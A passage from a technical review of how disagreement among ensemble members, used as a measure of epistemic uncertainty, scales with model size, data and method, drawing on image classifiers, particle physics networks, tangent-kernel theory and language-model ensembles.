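IVON, a form of variational inference built into the training algorithm, is the only method in the table that clearly gave the textbook result. Rosso and colleagues call the ResNet comparison preliminary, and one of its settings is odd. The user sets how many examples IVON's posterior should count, and a higher number makes the posterior narrower. The paper's appendix lists 1,281,167, the size of the ImageNet training set, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. If the appendix is right, the posterior was much narrower than the data justified, which would lower the disagreement for every network and might also affect the trend.

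For the vision transformers, the fitted exponents were below 0.2 in magnitude for every depth and patch size tested. At 0.2, doubling the parameter count P lowers disagreement by 13%, and halving disagreement takes 32 times as many parameters. Rosso and colleagues believe that larger transformers learn smoother representations and that this makes the dropout samples more alike. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that disagreement falls as a power law in P for ensembles of language models.

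Disagreement often falls as P increases, but not always. The ResNets show this most clearly, because the trend changed with the method even though the architectures and dataset were the same.

### Corrupted and unrelated images

Rosso and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. They report power laws in D on these images too, for both dropout and Markov chain sampling. They expected uncertainty to be higher on damaged images and to fall gradually as the training data filled in the surrounding space. The damaged images still show the classes the networks were trained on, so the results don't cover unfamiliar kinds of object. The curves also average over every type of damage and all five levels of severity, so they don't show whether the trend holds for the most severely damaged images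 alone.

Fellaji and Pennerath tested networks on images from outside the training classes, showing pictures of clothing to the perceptrons trained on digits and photographs of house numbers to those trained on CIFAR-10. For the digit networks, average disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images at every combination of width and training-set size, but with ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks got wider.

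For the CIFAR-10 networks, the gap reversed both in the hole, where large networks had little data, and at the opposite corner, where small networks had a lot of data. The small networks had low disagreement on CIFAR-10 test images, as they should, but even lower disagreement on house numbers. In both regions, disagreement tended to be higher on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, so using it to detect unfamiliar images worked worse than random guessing. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for the reversal in the small networks.

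Detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data, which is the combination most people would use in practice. The networks were simple perceptrons trained on at most the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, so it's unclear from this result whether detection keeps improving at larger scales.

### Measurements from particle physics

Physicists need error bars on results that depend on neural networks, so several groups have measured how a network's error varies with scale. Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 150 small perceptrons, differing only in their initial weights, at each training-set size. The tasks involved MNIST, CIFAR images and the energy of particles in a simulated detector. For each size, they recorded the average squared error on test data and its standard deviation across the 150 networks.

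As the training set grew, the average error and the variation between networks both fell as power laws with nearly the same exponent, so their ratio levelled off once the training set was large enough. If more data cut the average error to a tenth, the variation also fell to about a tenth. Calculations for infinitely wide networks, where theory gives the distribution of predictions directly, showed similar behaviour. More data thus makes the choice of random seed matter less in absolute terms, but just as much relative to the remaining error.

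Two networks can have equal losses and be wrong about different images, so variation in the loss is not the same as disagreement. The ratio is also probably constant only on tasks with little irreducible loss. On a noisy task, the average loss would level off while the variation kept shrinking, so the ratio would fall toward zero.

In some physics problems the floor really is close to zero. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, studied networks that replace slow calculations of how likely a particle interaction is. The calculated targets contain almost no noise, so nearly all of the test loss is reducible. This makes it possible to estimate how fast the loss should fall with D:

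1. If D training points fill a space with d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to D^(−1/d).
2. A network that learns the correct slope around each point makes an error proportional to the square of that distance.
3. The squared error is then proportional to the fourth power of the distance, or D^(−4/d).

An interaction that produces n particles has d = 3n − 4 dimensions. The exponent should be at least 0.8 with three particles and at least 0.29 with six. These are lower limits because a network can also learn some of the curvature around each point. Bahl and colleagues found that the number of particles did bound the scaling across different interactions. So even when the true floor is known, more data does not reduce error at a single rate.

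In *Know What You Don't Flow*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) trained Bayesian normalizing flows, which have a distribution over each weight instead of a single value, to learn the probability density of particle collisions. They measured uncertainty as the posterior standard deviation of the density, not as the entropy-based disagreement. On a two-dimensional toy problem with 125 to 512,000 training points, this standard deviation was proportional to 1/√D, so it fell 64-fold over the whole range.

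Butter and colleagues also trained a second kind of flow to predict its own error against the known density. When they added artificial noise to the density, this error estimate changed with the noise, unlike the Bayesian estimate. It stayed constant as D grew. They call it systematic uncertainty, and it includes error from the training procedure; for example, it grew with the learning rate. Better training could remove that error, so it counts as epistemic under the usual definition, but the Bayesian posterior does not include it.

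For a realistic test, one study simulated collisions that produce a pair of top quarks and trained networks on 2,500 to 2.4 million of them. It compared a network with 1.3 million parameters to one with 6.4 million. On the smallest training sets, the larger network had the wider posterior. The study attributes this to a known instability, in which weights that the data do not constrain drift back to the prior. At around 100,000 collisions, the two networks scaled identically.

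With still more data, both networks departed slightly from the power law. Butter and colleagues say this happened once the number of events reached the number of network parameters, and suspect that systematic error was contributing to the Bayesian estimate. But the largest training set had fewer events than the larger network's 6.4 million parameters, so that network departed earlier than their rule implies. The experiment shows that a power law can start to fail at large D, but it doesn't establish that the number of parameters determines where.

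### Can enough data make epistemic uncertainty negligible?

Rosso and colleagues use their results to answer people who see no need for Bayesian methods when data are plentiful. They conclude that even a lot of data is "typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible". They also extrapolate their fitted lines to estimate how much data would make the members' predictions indistinguishable at a chosen numerical precision.

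A power law never reaches zero, so what matters in practice is how fast it falls. Reducing disagreement by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as much data if the exponent is 1, 10,000 times as much if it is 0.5, and 10 billion times as much if it is 0.2. Since the exponent changes with the method, the existing data could appear nearly sufficient under one method, while no feasible amount would appear sufficient under another.

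The CIFAR experiments also cover only a fourfold range of D, with four points on each line. If disagreement were 1 unit with 12,500 images and 0.5 with 50,000, a power law with exponent 0.5 would fit both points, but so would a curve that falls as 1/D toward a floor of one third of a unit. The curves differ by at most about 6% between those sizes, so four points could easily fail to distinguish them. At 5 million images, however, the power law predicts 0.05 units and the other curve predicts 0.33.

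Another problem with dropout is that its rate stays the same however much data the network has seen, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from this imposed randomness. Disagreement also followed power laws in deep ensembles, which don't have this problem, so the power-law claim does not depend on dropout alone.

The claim is false as a universal rule, because in the two-dimensional flow problem posterior width kept shrinking at the classical rate and would eventually fall below any practical threshold. The claim is plausible for large models on complicated data, but disagreement is weak evidence for or against it. Networks can keep disagreeing for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge, and they can agree almost completely after seeing very little data. The loss is better evidence. Under the fits to Chinchilla and C4, limited data still accounted for roughly 0.08 to 0.14 nats per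 token of reducible loss after 1.4 trillion tokens, although those figures depend on the assumed form of the scaling law.

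## Why ensemble members agree more as networks grow

Networks trained from different random seeds may agree because the data determine the answer, but they can also agree for reasons unrelated to the data. Kirsch calls the fall in measured disagreement as models grow "epistemic uncertainty collapse", and suspects that large networks average out their differences internally. Very wide networks may also agree because they all approach the same function, whatever their seed. Or the networks may differ as much as before but become more confident, which lowers the disagreement measured by the entropy formula.

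### Disagreement between groups of networks

Kirsch starts with a case simple enough for a proof. Take M groups of K networks, average the predictions within each group, and treat each group as one ensemble member. Let pᵢⱼ be the prediction of network j in group i, p̄ᵢ the average of group i, and p̄ the average of all the networks. The disagreement among all the networks then splits in two:

H(p̄) − average H(pᵢⱼ) = [H(p̄) − average H(p̄ᵢ)] + [average H(p̄ᵢ) − average H(pᵢⱼ)]

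This is the chain rule for mutual information. The first bracket is the disagreement between groups, and the second is the average disagreement within a group.

As K grows with M fixed, the law of large numbers implies that each group's average approaches the average over every network the training procedure could produce. The disagreement within each group and the disagreement among all M × K networks both approach the disagreement in that whole population. The left side and the second bracket therefore approach the same value, so the first bracket approaches zero. For example, if half of all possible networks give class A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give 0.1, every large group averages about 0.5. The groups then agree almost perfectly, even though the networks within each one still disagree by 0.368 nats.

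The proof doesn't depend on what the networks have learned. In a toy regression problem with four training points, Kirsch trained ten groups of small networks, with 1 to 64 networks per group. The groups disagreed less as they grew, even far from the training points. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also disagreed less as they gained trees.

Kirsch also divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. The paper's text calls them Wide-ResNet-28-1 models, but a figure caption calls them ResNet-50s. As the groups grew, disagreement on photographs of house numbers concentrated at lower values, and disagreement became a slightly worse way to distinguish those photographs from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch considers this loss large enough to cancel disagreement's advantage over simpler detection methods.

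Part of the fall comes from the experiment's design. The number of groups shrank from 24 to two, and two members give a lower estimate of disagreement than 24 drawn from the same population. If the networks differ only slightly, two groups of 12 should show about 1/23 of the disagreement among the 24 single networks. Averaging over 12 networks reduces disagreement by a factor of 12, and having only two groups reduces it by a further factor of nearly two. The toy regression avoids this problem because it always used ten groups. In both experiments, disagreement fell even though the amount of training data per network did not change.

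### Does a wide network contain a hidden ensemble?

Kirsch's hypothesis about single networks goes further than the proof. Each unit adds up the outputs of many units in the previous layer, and many image classifiers average over positions in the image just before their final layer. If these components make partly independent errors, a wide network would act like the average of a group of networks, and an ensemble of wide networks would act like a collection of such groups. But a network's units train together on one loss, so unlike the networks in a group, they aren't independent samples.

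Kirsch tested the idea by training ten perceptrons on MNIST at each of several widths, the narrowest with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The detection score in the last row is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of clothing produces more disagreement than a randomly chosen digit.

| Width relative to the narrowest | 1 | 4 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on digits | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
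| Disagreement on clothing | 0.228 | 0.192 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Accuracy on digits | 98.0% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Detection score for clothing | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.847 | 0.848 |

Disagreement fell with width, as Fellaji and Pennerath had found on the same dataset, while accuracy barely changed. But it fell much less than it would if wider networks simply averaged more independent components. Averaging 128 times as many components would reduce the variance to 1/128, and disagreement would fall by a similar factor. Disagreement actually fell about fourfold on digits and twofold on clothing, where it stopped falling at 32 times the base width. Strongly correlated components could produce this plateau, as could a source of disagreement that width doesn't affect.

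Kirsch then tried to extract an ensemble from one network, a perceptron 64 times the base width. The method left the weights unchanged and learned ten sets of on-off masks, each selecting some of the network's units. The masks were trained to differ from one another and to give a low training loss. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. A wide network therefore contains varied sub-networks that can do the task. But because the masks were trained to differ, the result is weak evidence that the full network's output is an average of the outputs of such sub-networks. The predictive entropy of the sub-networks' averaged prediction was also worse at detecting clothing than the full network's predictive entropy.

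Kirsch removed the averaging over positions from pretrained image classifiers to get a separate prediction for each region of an image, with up to 49 regions for the ResNets. Because the final layer is linear, the network's raw scores are exactly the average of the regions' scores. With the largest number of regions, disagreement among them was better overall than the original network's entropy at identifying images with errors or high loss, but calibration was worse. After Kirsch rescaled the raw scores to improve calibration, the advantage held only for the images with the lowest uncertainty. Regions can also disagree because they show different things, such as a dog's head and a patch of grass, and this needn't reflect a lack of knowledge about the picture. Kirsch calls the results mixed and accepts that they don't establish internal averaging as the cause of the collapse.

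### Infinitely wide networks

Kirsch also connects the hypothesis to neural tangent kernel theory, saying that infinitely wide networks all reach the same function regardless of their initial weights. This is wrong for the limit the theory describes, although right for a different one.

The tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. In the tangent-kernel limit, each weight moves so little that the output is effectively linear in the weights, and the kernel stays fixed during training. The kernel is also the same for every seed. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what such a network computes. After training to convergence on squared error, its output for an input x is

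f(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) yᵢ + [f₀(x) − Σ aᵢ(x) f₀(xᵢ)].

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the training inputs and targets, f₀ is the random function the network computed before training, and the coefficients aᵢ(x) come from the kernel. The first sum is the same for every seed, but the bracketed term varies because each seed gives a different f₀. Training cancels f₀ completely at the training inputs and only partly elsewhere.

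Suppose there is one training input, and the initial outputs at that input and at x each have variance 1 across seeds, with a correlation of 0.5. If a(x) is 0.8, the variance at x after training is 1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.84, so an ensemble of infinitely wide networks would still have 84% of its initial variance at x.

Lee and colleagues checked the formula on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 examples. Between two training inputs, the mean and variance of the outputs closely matched the formula throughout training. They note that this remaining variation does not generally match a Bayesian posterior. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) give it a posterior interpretation by adding to each member a random function that training cannot change. In the infinite-width limit, their ensembles make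 more cautious predictions than standard ones.

In networks of finite width, the kernel also varies with the seed. Kobayashi, Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) separated the two sources of variance in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*. The variance from the initial function remains at infinite width, while the terms involving kernel noise shrink in proportion to 1/width. Measurements on ensembles of 100 linearised networks agreed with this. Disagreement can therefore fall as networks widen and then level off above zero. Kirsch's results on clothing follow this pattern, but those perceptrons used a different loss and may not have been close to the tangent-kernel limit.

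Subtracting a network's initial function from its output makes Kirsch's statement correct. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) did this and found that the variance of the output fell as 1/width, both for networks near the tangent-kernel limit and for networks that learned new internal features.

### Where different seeds do converge

Feature-learning limits remove the initial function by scaling the output down more than the tangent-kernel limit does. Before training, the unscaled output of a network of width w is a sum of w random terms that partly cancel, so its typical size grows as √w. The tangent-kernel limit divides this sum by √w, which keeps the initial function at a constant size, while a feature-learning limit divides it by w, which shrinks the initial function toward zero as the network widens. A larger learning rate compensates for the smaller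 output and lets the internal features change by the same amount at any width.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023) tested this scaling on images and text. The variance across seeds fell in inverse proportion to width, and wide networks had similar losses and nearly the same raw scores on individual test examples. The required width depended on the task. ResNets with about 128 channels per layer were wide enough for a full pass through five million small images. ImageNet required about 512 channels for four passes, and transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through a collection of Wikipedia text. Some language models are wider than that, so models trained from different seeds could plausibly agree in practice. On CIFAR-10, networks with the tangent-kernel scaling were not consistent over the same range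 of widths.

Several conditions limit the result. Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed, but on the harder tasks, narrower networks diverged from wider ones as training continued. Repeated passes over the same data could enlarge the differences, and variance across seeds was much larger when half the labels were wrong. All members of an ensemble saw the examples in the same order, so the measurements exclude the disagreement that different data orders cause in an ordinary deep ensemble.

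Their results also count against a simple version of Kirsch's hypothesis, in which a wide network does nothing more than average narrow ones. Averaging many narrow networks removed the variance across seeds, but when each training example appeared only once, a single wide network still had a lower loss than the averaged narrow networks.

More data can make it harder for networks to match their infinite-width limit. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, a 2022 study of polynomial regression, networks performed worse than their infinite-width counterparts once the training set was large enough, because of variance from initialisation. This could begin at a training set size proportional to the square root of the width, in which case doubling the data would require four times the width to avoid the gap. Stronger feature learning delayed the onset. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023),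 in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, found a possible reason in two-layer networks, where feature learning can reduce the variance of the predictions during training. But in deeper networks, strong feature learning can also make kernel variance build up from layer to layer.

Even if networks trained from different seeds all converge on the same function, that function still depends on the D training examples and can be badly wrong if D is too small.

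### How confidence lowers disagreement

Disagreement can also fall while the networks' raw scores differ as much as ever. In a two-class problem, the logit z is the difference between the two raw scores, and the probability of class A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let V be the variance of the logits across the ensemble. The approximation that Rosso and colleagues used for the two-moons problem follows in three steps:

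1. Disagreement is the average of KL(pₘ‖p̄). When pₘ is close to p̄, this divergence is about (pₘ − p̄)² / [2p̄(1 − p̄)].
2. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so pₘ − p̄ is about p̄(1 − p̄) times the difference between the member's logit and the average logit.
3. Substituting the second expression into the first and averaging over members gives ½ · p̄(1 − p̄) · V.

With V = 1, the approximation gives a disagreement of about 0.125 nats at p̄ = 0.5 and 0.005 nats at p̄ = 0.99. It is reasonably accurate for logit differences of this size. For two members whose logits are one unit above and below the average, the exact calculation gives 0.111 nats when the average logit corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and 0.005 nats when it corresponds to 0.99.

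This fall in disagreement is misleading if the ensemble's confidence is misplaced, because the reducible loss can then be large despite the low disagreement. If the ensemble is right to be 99% confident, low disagreement is appropriate because small differences in its logits matter little. The same approximation applies to reducible loss, so an error of one logit unit adds about 0.125 nats near a probability of 0.5 but only 0.005 nats near 0.99.

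Growing confidence may explain part of Kirsch's MNIST result. The reported log loss on the digits fell from 0.002 at the base width to less than 0.0000001 at 128 times that width. These can't be averages over all the test images, because the 1.5% that the widest ensemble got wrong would alone add at least 0.01 nats to the average. If the numbers are medians, confidence on a typical digit rose greatly with width, and disagreement would have fallen even if V had stayed the same. Reporting the variance of the logits alongside disagreement would help distinguish this effect from real convergence between seeds.

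### Limits on what a small ensemble can report

A finite ensemble also limits the values that disagreement can take, as Christensen and colleagues worked out in September 2026. Suppose all five members of an ensemble are completely certain, so the aleatoric estimate is zero. Disagreement is then zero if they all choose class A, and 0.500 nats if one chooses B instead. A value in between requires at least one unsure member, which raises the aleatoric estimate.

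The table covers cases where four members are certain of A and the fifth gives B some probability. With two classes and five members, no other predictions with the same total uncertainty have a larger epistemic share.

| Fifth member's probability for B | Aleatoric (nats) | Disagreement (nats) | Epistemic share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.187 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
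| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 22% |

In the last row, the averaged prediction has 99.8% confidence, and less than a quarter of its uncertainty can count as epistemic, regardless of what the five networks have learned.

For M members, every impossible combination has an aleatoric estimate below log(2)/M, which is 0.139 nats for five members and 0.069 for ten. Christensen and colleagues proved that, for two classes, cases like those in the table form the boundary between possible and impossible combinations. For more classes this is a conjecture, which their results from simulations and trained networks support.

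They then trained EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, with 4 to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, holding out three of the ten classes as unfamiliar test images. The epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates both fell as the networks grew, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks. Accuracy improved, and so did detection of the unfamiliar classes, which depends only on how the images rank by uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate is supposed to measure label noise, but it often detected unfamiliar images better than disagreement between ensemble members did.

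Christensen and colleagues argue that the boundary helps explain the collapse, because larger networks make more confident predictions, so more of their results fall where the epistemic share has to be small. But the boundary doesn't force confident networks to agree. It allows four networks to be certain of A while a fifth is certain of B, which gives no aleatoric uncertainty and a lot of disagreement. The boundary restricts the epistemic share only when total uncertainty is already low, so it can't explain why the members came to agree.

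Adding members raises the epistemic share, and Christensen and colleagues present this as a way to reduce the collapse. Much of the increase comes from a more accurate estimate, since small ensembles underestimate the disagreement in the population they come from. When the researchers adjusted for this bias, average disagreement stayed mostly flat as M grew. Higher confidence still lowers the epistemic share, however many members there are. With a logit variance of 1 and unlimited members, the approximation above puts it at about 18% when the averaged probability is 0.5, 9% at 0.99 and 5% at 0.9999.

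## How much of a language model's error an ensemble can detect

Larger networks disagree less with each other and make smaller errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that in language models, error falls faster than disagreement. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the error as models get larger, which makes it a better guide to error. Most of the error still doesn't show up as disagreement.

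### Visible and invisible error

There are two standard ways to pool the predictions of an ensemble's M members. Arithmetic pooling averages the probabilities, as a deep ensemble normally does. Geometric pooling averages their logarithms and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

- arithmetic pool: p(k) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(k)
- geometric pool: p(k) = (1/Z) exp[(1/M) Σ log pₘ(k)]

Z is the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Let L̄ be the average loss of the members, L_pool the loss of the pooled prediction and E the irreducible loss. Then

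L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

The left side is the members' average reducible loss. The first bracket is the spread, the part of that loss that pooling removes, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call visible. The second bracket is the reducible loss that remains after pooling, which they call invisible.

With geometric pooling, we can compute the spread without knowing the correct label. Taking the logarithm of the geometric formula shows that pooling changes the loss by log Z, whichever label is correct. The spread for an input is therefore −log Z, which is zero when all members agree and positive otherwise. With arithmetic pooling, the reduction in loss depends on which label is correct.

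Suppose two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to class A. The geometric pool gives 0.667 and the arithmetic pool gives 0.65. The table shows the split in nats, rounded, for two possible true probabilities.

| True probability of A | Members' average reducible loss | Geometric: visible | Geometric: invisible | Arithmetic: visible | Arithmetic: invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
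| 0.9 | 0.202 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.035 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 0.512 | 0.053 | 0.460 | 0.087 | 0.426 |

The geometric spread is 26% of the members' error in the first row and 10% in the second. The members' predictions are the same in both rows, so nothing in the ensemble's output shows which row applies. The entropy-based disagreement is 0.051 nats in both rows, close to the geometric spread, as it generally is when the members' predictions are similar.

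Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, proved a general version of this result. For many losses, there is a way to pool the members' predictions that makes the ensemble's loss equal to the members' average loss minus a disagreement term that doesn't depend on the label. For log loss, that method is geometric pooling. They also proved that no such term exists for the error rate, however the votes are combined.

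Combining the members' predictions doesn't remove errors they all share. A small network can't represent the true probabilities of language, and other networks of the same size fall short in similar ways, whatever their random seeds. Members trained on the same data also share the errors caused by gaps in it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see this as a limit on Bayesian methods too. A posterior over the weights of one architecture assigns no probability to functions that the architecture can't compute, so its width can't reflect the resulting error.

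Vyas and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they compared averaged narrow networks with a single wide one. The gap was much larger than the loss that ensembling removed, and it grew on harder tasks. They measured it against their widest network, as an approximation of an infinitely wide one, not against the true probabilities.

Pooling the members' predictions removes the error that shows up as disagreement between them. The spread of their predictions does not reveal any of the reducible loss that remains, so it is a better measure of how wrong a typical member is than of how wrong the ensemble is.

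### How spread and error fall with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons among publicly released models and trained small models that predict text one character at a time. In the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families of open research models, the ensemble members differed only in their random seeds. For the Qwen family, they paired models of similar size from two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The largest comparison paired two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models that share their early training.

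The test text was 96 passages from web pages collected in August 2026, about 430,000 bytes in all. The models were less likely to have trained on text this recent. The results are per byte because the model families divide text into different tokens. Small ensembles underestimate the spread of a large one, so the researchers multiplied each spread by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of models in the ensemble. This doubles the spread for a pair. The spreads and visible shares below are therefore estimates for a large ensemble.

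The spread fell as a power law in the number of parameters, P^(−γ). The table compares γ with the exponent for a single model's reducible loss. The sizes listed are those used to fit the spread, and some of the loss fits cover a wider range.

| Family | Parameters | Members | Spread exponent γ | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 to 405 million | 6 to 10 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.162 | 0.253 |
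| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.152 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.5 to 15 billion | 2 | 0.118 | 0.222 and 0.247 |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.200 | 0.313 |
| Character-level models | 0.9 to 170 million | 2 or 3 | 0.082 | 0.164 |

Between the smallest and largest Delphi models, the spread, which is the visible part of the members' reducible loss, fell by 48%, from 0.031 to 0.016 nats per byte. The invisible part fell by 68%, from 0.300 to 0.096. The visible share therefore rose from 9.3% to 14.4%, leaving about six-sevenths of the largest models' reducible loss invisible. The larger models also trained on more text, so not all of the fall is due to size.

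### How certain is the rising share?

The visible share depends on the irreducible loss, although the spread does not. The Delphi percentages assume an irreducible loss of 0.334 nats per byte, the lowest loss that any single model achieved on the test text, but the true value could be lower. At 0.260, the bottom of the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider, the same measurements give shares of 7.6% and 8.7%, so the share barely rises. Below about 0.20, the Delphi trend would reverse. The trends in the other public families reverse at similar or lower values.

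The data also fit two incompatible descriptions. In the first, the total reducible loss follows a power law. The spread falls more slowly than this loss, so the visible share would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible. In the second, the invisible part follows its own power law, and the share approaches 100% without reaching it. To compare the two, the researchers predicted the loss of each Pythia size from the other sizes. The typical error was 0.0075 nats per byte for the first and 0.0085 for the second. For the Qwen pairs on the recent text, both errors were 0.0032.

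The second description projects visible shares of 17% to 33% for public models with a trillion parameters. The range widens to between 10% and 42% when uncertainty in the floor is included. No ensemble in the study comes close to testing the projection with independent seeds, because the DeepSeek pair shares its early training.

Most of the ensembles have only two or three members. Pythia has more, but its exponent γ still depends on which runs are included. The researchers dropped Pythia runs whose loss was well above the median for their size. Keeping them raises γ from 0.138 to 0.169, and leaving out the two smallest sizes raises it to 0.200. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that, among Pythia models with 410 million parameters, the two whose loss had spiked during training differed from the others much more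 than the others differed from one another. Such runs can reasonably be treated as failures, but they came from the same training procedure, so dropping them understates how much its results vary.

The study is a recent preprint, and its exact exponents are provisional. The finding that spread shrinks slowly is better supported, because it appears in every family and with both pooling methods.

### More data, longer context and harder text

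Beyond about 25 bytes of training text per parameter, more data changed the spread little in the character-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. They could test this properly only on those models, for which they completed the learning-rate schedule separately at each amount of data. In the image classifiers of Rosso and colleagues, by contrast, disagreement usually kept falling as D grew.

An earlier study shows what can happen in the early phase. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five Pythia runs at each of five sizes and measured the average KL divergence between pairs of runs:

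1. For about 16 training steps, all the models gave nearly uniform predictions.
2. Until about step 256, they rapidly became more alike as they learned how common each word is.
3. Until about step 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use context, each in its own way.
4. After that they slowly became more alike again, faster in larger models. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

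The loss fell throughout. At step 256 the models agreed closely because none of them had learned much beyond word frequencies. At the end of training they agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but differed more on rare words than they had before training. These checkpoints come from the middle of a learning-rate schedule, so unlike the character-level experiment, they don't isolate the effect of data.

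Longer context had a similarly small effect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave three Qwen pairs up to 32,768 tokens of context from books and had them predict the same words each time. The spread fell substantially over about the first 16 tokens, but each doubling of the context after that lowered it by only 0.001 to 0.002 nats per token. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, the spread rose slightly.

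The kind of text had a larger effect on the spread. It was higher on chess games, chemical formulas written as strings, folk tunes in text notation and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times higher. It still fell roughly as a power law in P. An uncertainty measure should be higher on specialised text, but nobody knows the irreducible loss for these kinds of text, so the share of reducible error that the ensemble detects could be higher or lower than on web pages.

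Within ordinary text, the spread fell more slowly on difficult tokens. The researchers sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain a separate 7-billion-parameter model was about them, then followed the same groups across Pythia sizes. Difficult tokens made up a growing share of the spread, which may explain why the overall exponent is so small. Growing confidence about easy tokens may also contribute, because it lowers disagreement by itself.

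The spread between ensemble members can show where errors are largest even when it reveals only a small share of the total error. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions in place of the unknown true probabilities. They predicted the members' error in each context either from the spread or from one member's predictive entropy. The table gives the fraction of the variation in error that each predictor explained for the largest models tested.

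| | Pythia | DataDecide (C4) | Qwen | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

For the character-level models, entropy did better at every size. The results for Qwen and Delphi also have a weakness, because the stronger model came from the same family, so any error it shared with the smaller models counted as correct.

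### Members that share part of their training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive. Late branching is a cheaper alternative, in which one model trains for a while and copies of it then continue separately, seeing the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their character-level models, comparing each branched pair with a pair trained separately from the start. If b is the amount of training before the split and T the total, then

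share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445.

| Split after this share of training | 0.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread lost according to the law | 8% | 34% | 63% | 70% | 82% |

Branching a pair of models halfway through training saves a quarter of the training computation but loses about 63% of the spread. The latest split tested was at 62.5% of training, so the last column is an extrapolation. The law must also fail close to the end of training, because it predicts a loss of 86% for a split at the very end, when the two models would be identical and all the spread would be lost.

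The experiment had only one original model and one continuation per size and branching point. After the latest split, the second-smallest model kept 25% of the independent spread and the largest, with 170 million parameters, kept 38%. Sharing may therefore reduce diversity less in larger models, but the experiment is too small to establish this.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) further reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs. The pretrained weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only small corrections to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. Keeping even five large models in memory is often impossible, so Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, proposed training several adapters on one model. They reported that the ensemble gave consistently better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than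 a single fine-tuned model.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters from their latest branching point. The spread between the adapters was two to four times smaller than between copies with all weights trained, and 9% to 18% of the spread between independent models. Larger adapters lowered the members' loss but didn't reliably restore the spread. The adapters also used different optimiser settings from the full copies, so the number of trainable weights may not be the only cause of the smaller spread.

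If these proportions also held for the larger public models, where ensembles trained from independent seeds reveal about 9% to 14% of the error, an adapter ensemble would reveal only about 1% to 3%. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different models, but it suggests that agreement within an adapter ensemble is a poor measure of what the pretrained model has yet to learn.

Other research on fine-tuning supports this. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss, which limits their diversity. Exploring the basin more thoroughly improved the ensembles, but leaving it lost the benefits of pretraining. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that when there was little data for fine-tuning,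 ensembles of separately pretrained models were better than ensembles made by fine-tuning one model several times.

A single basin contains varied solutions. In *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), ensembles confined to one basin were much worse than deep ensembles when the search used no information from other basins. When the search used that information, ensembles of convolutional networks in one basin nearly matched deep ensembles, though the results for vision transformers were less clear. The varied solutions are hard to find with little compute, since the successful method first needed networks from the other basins.

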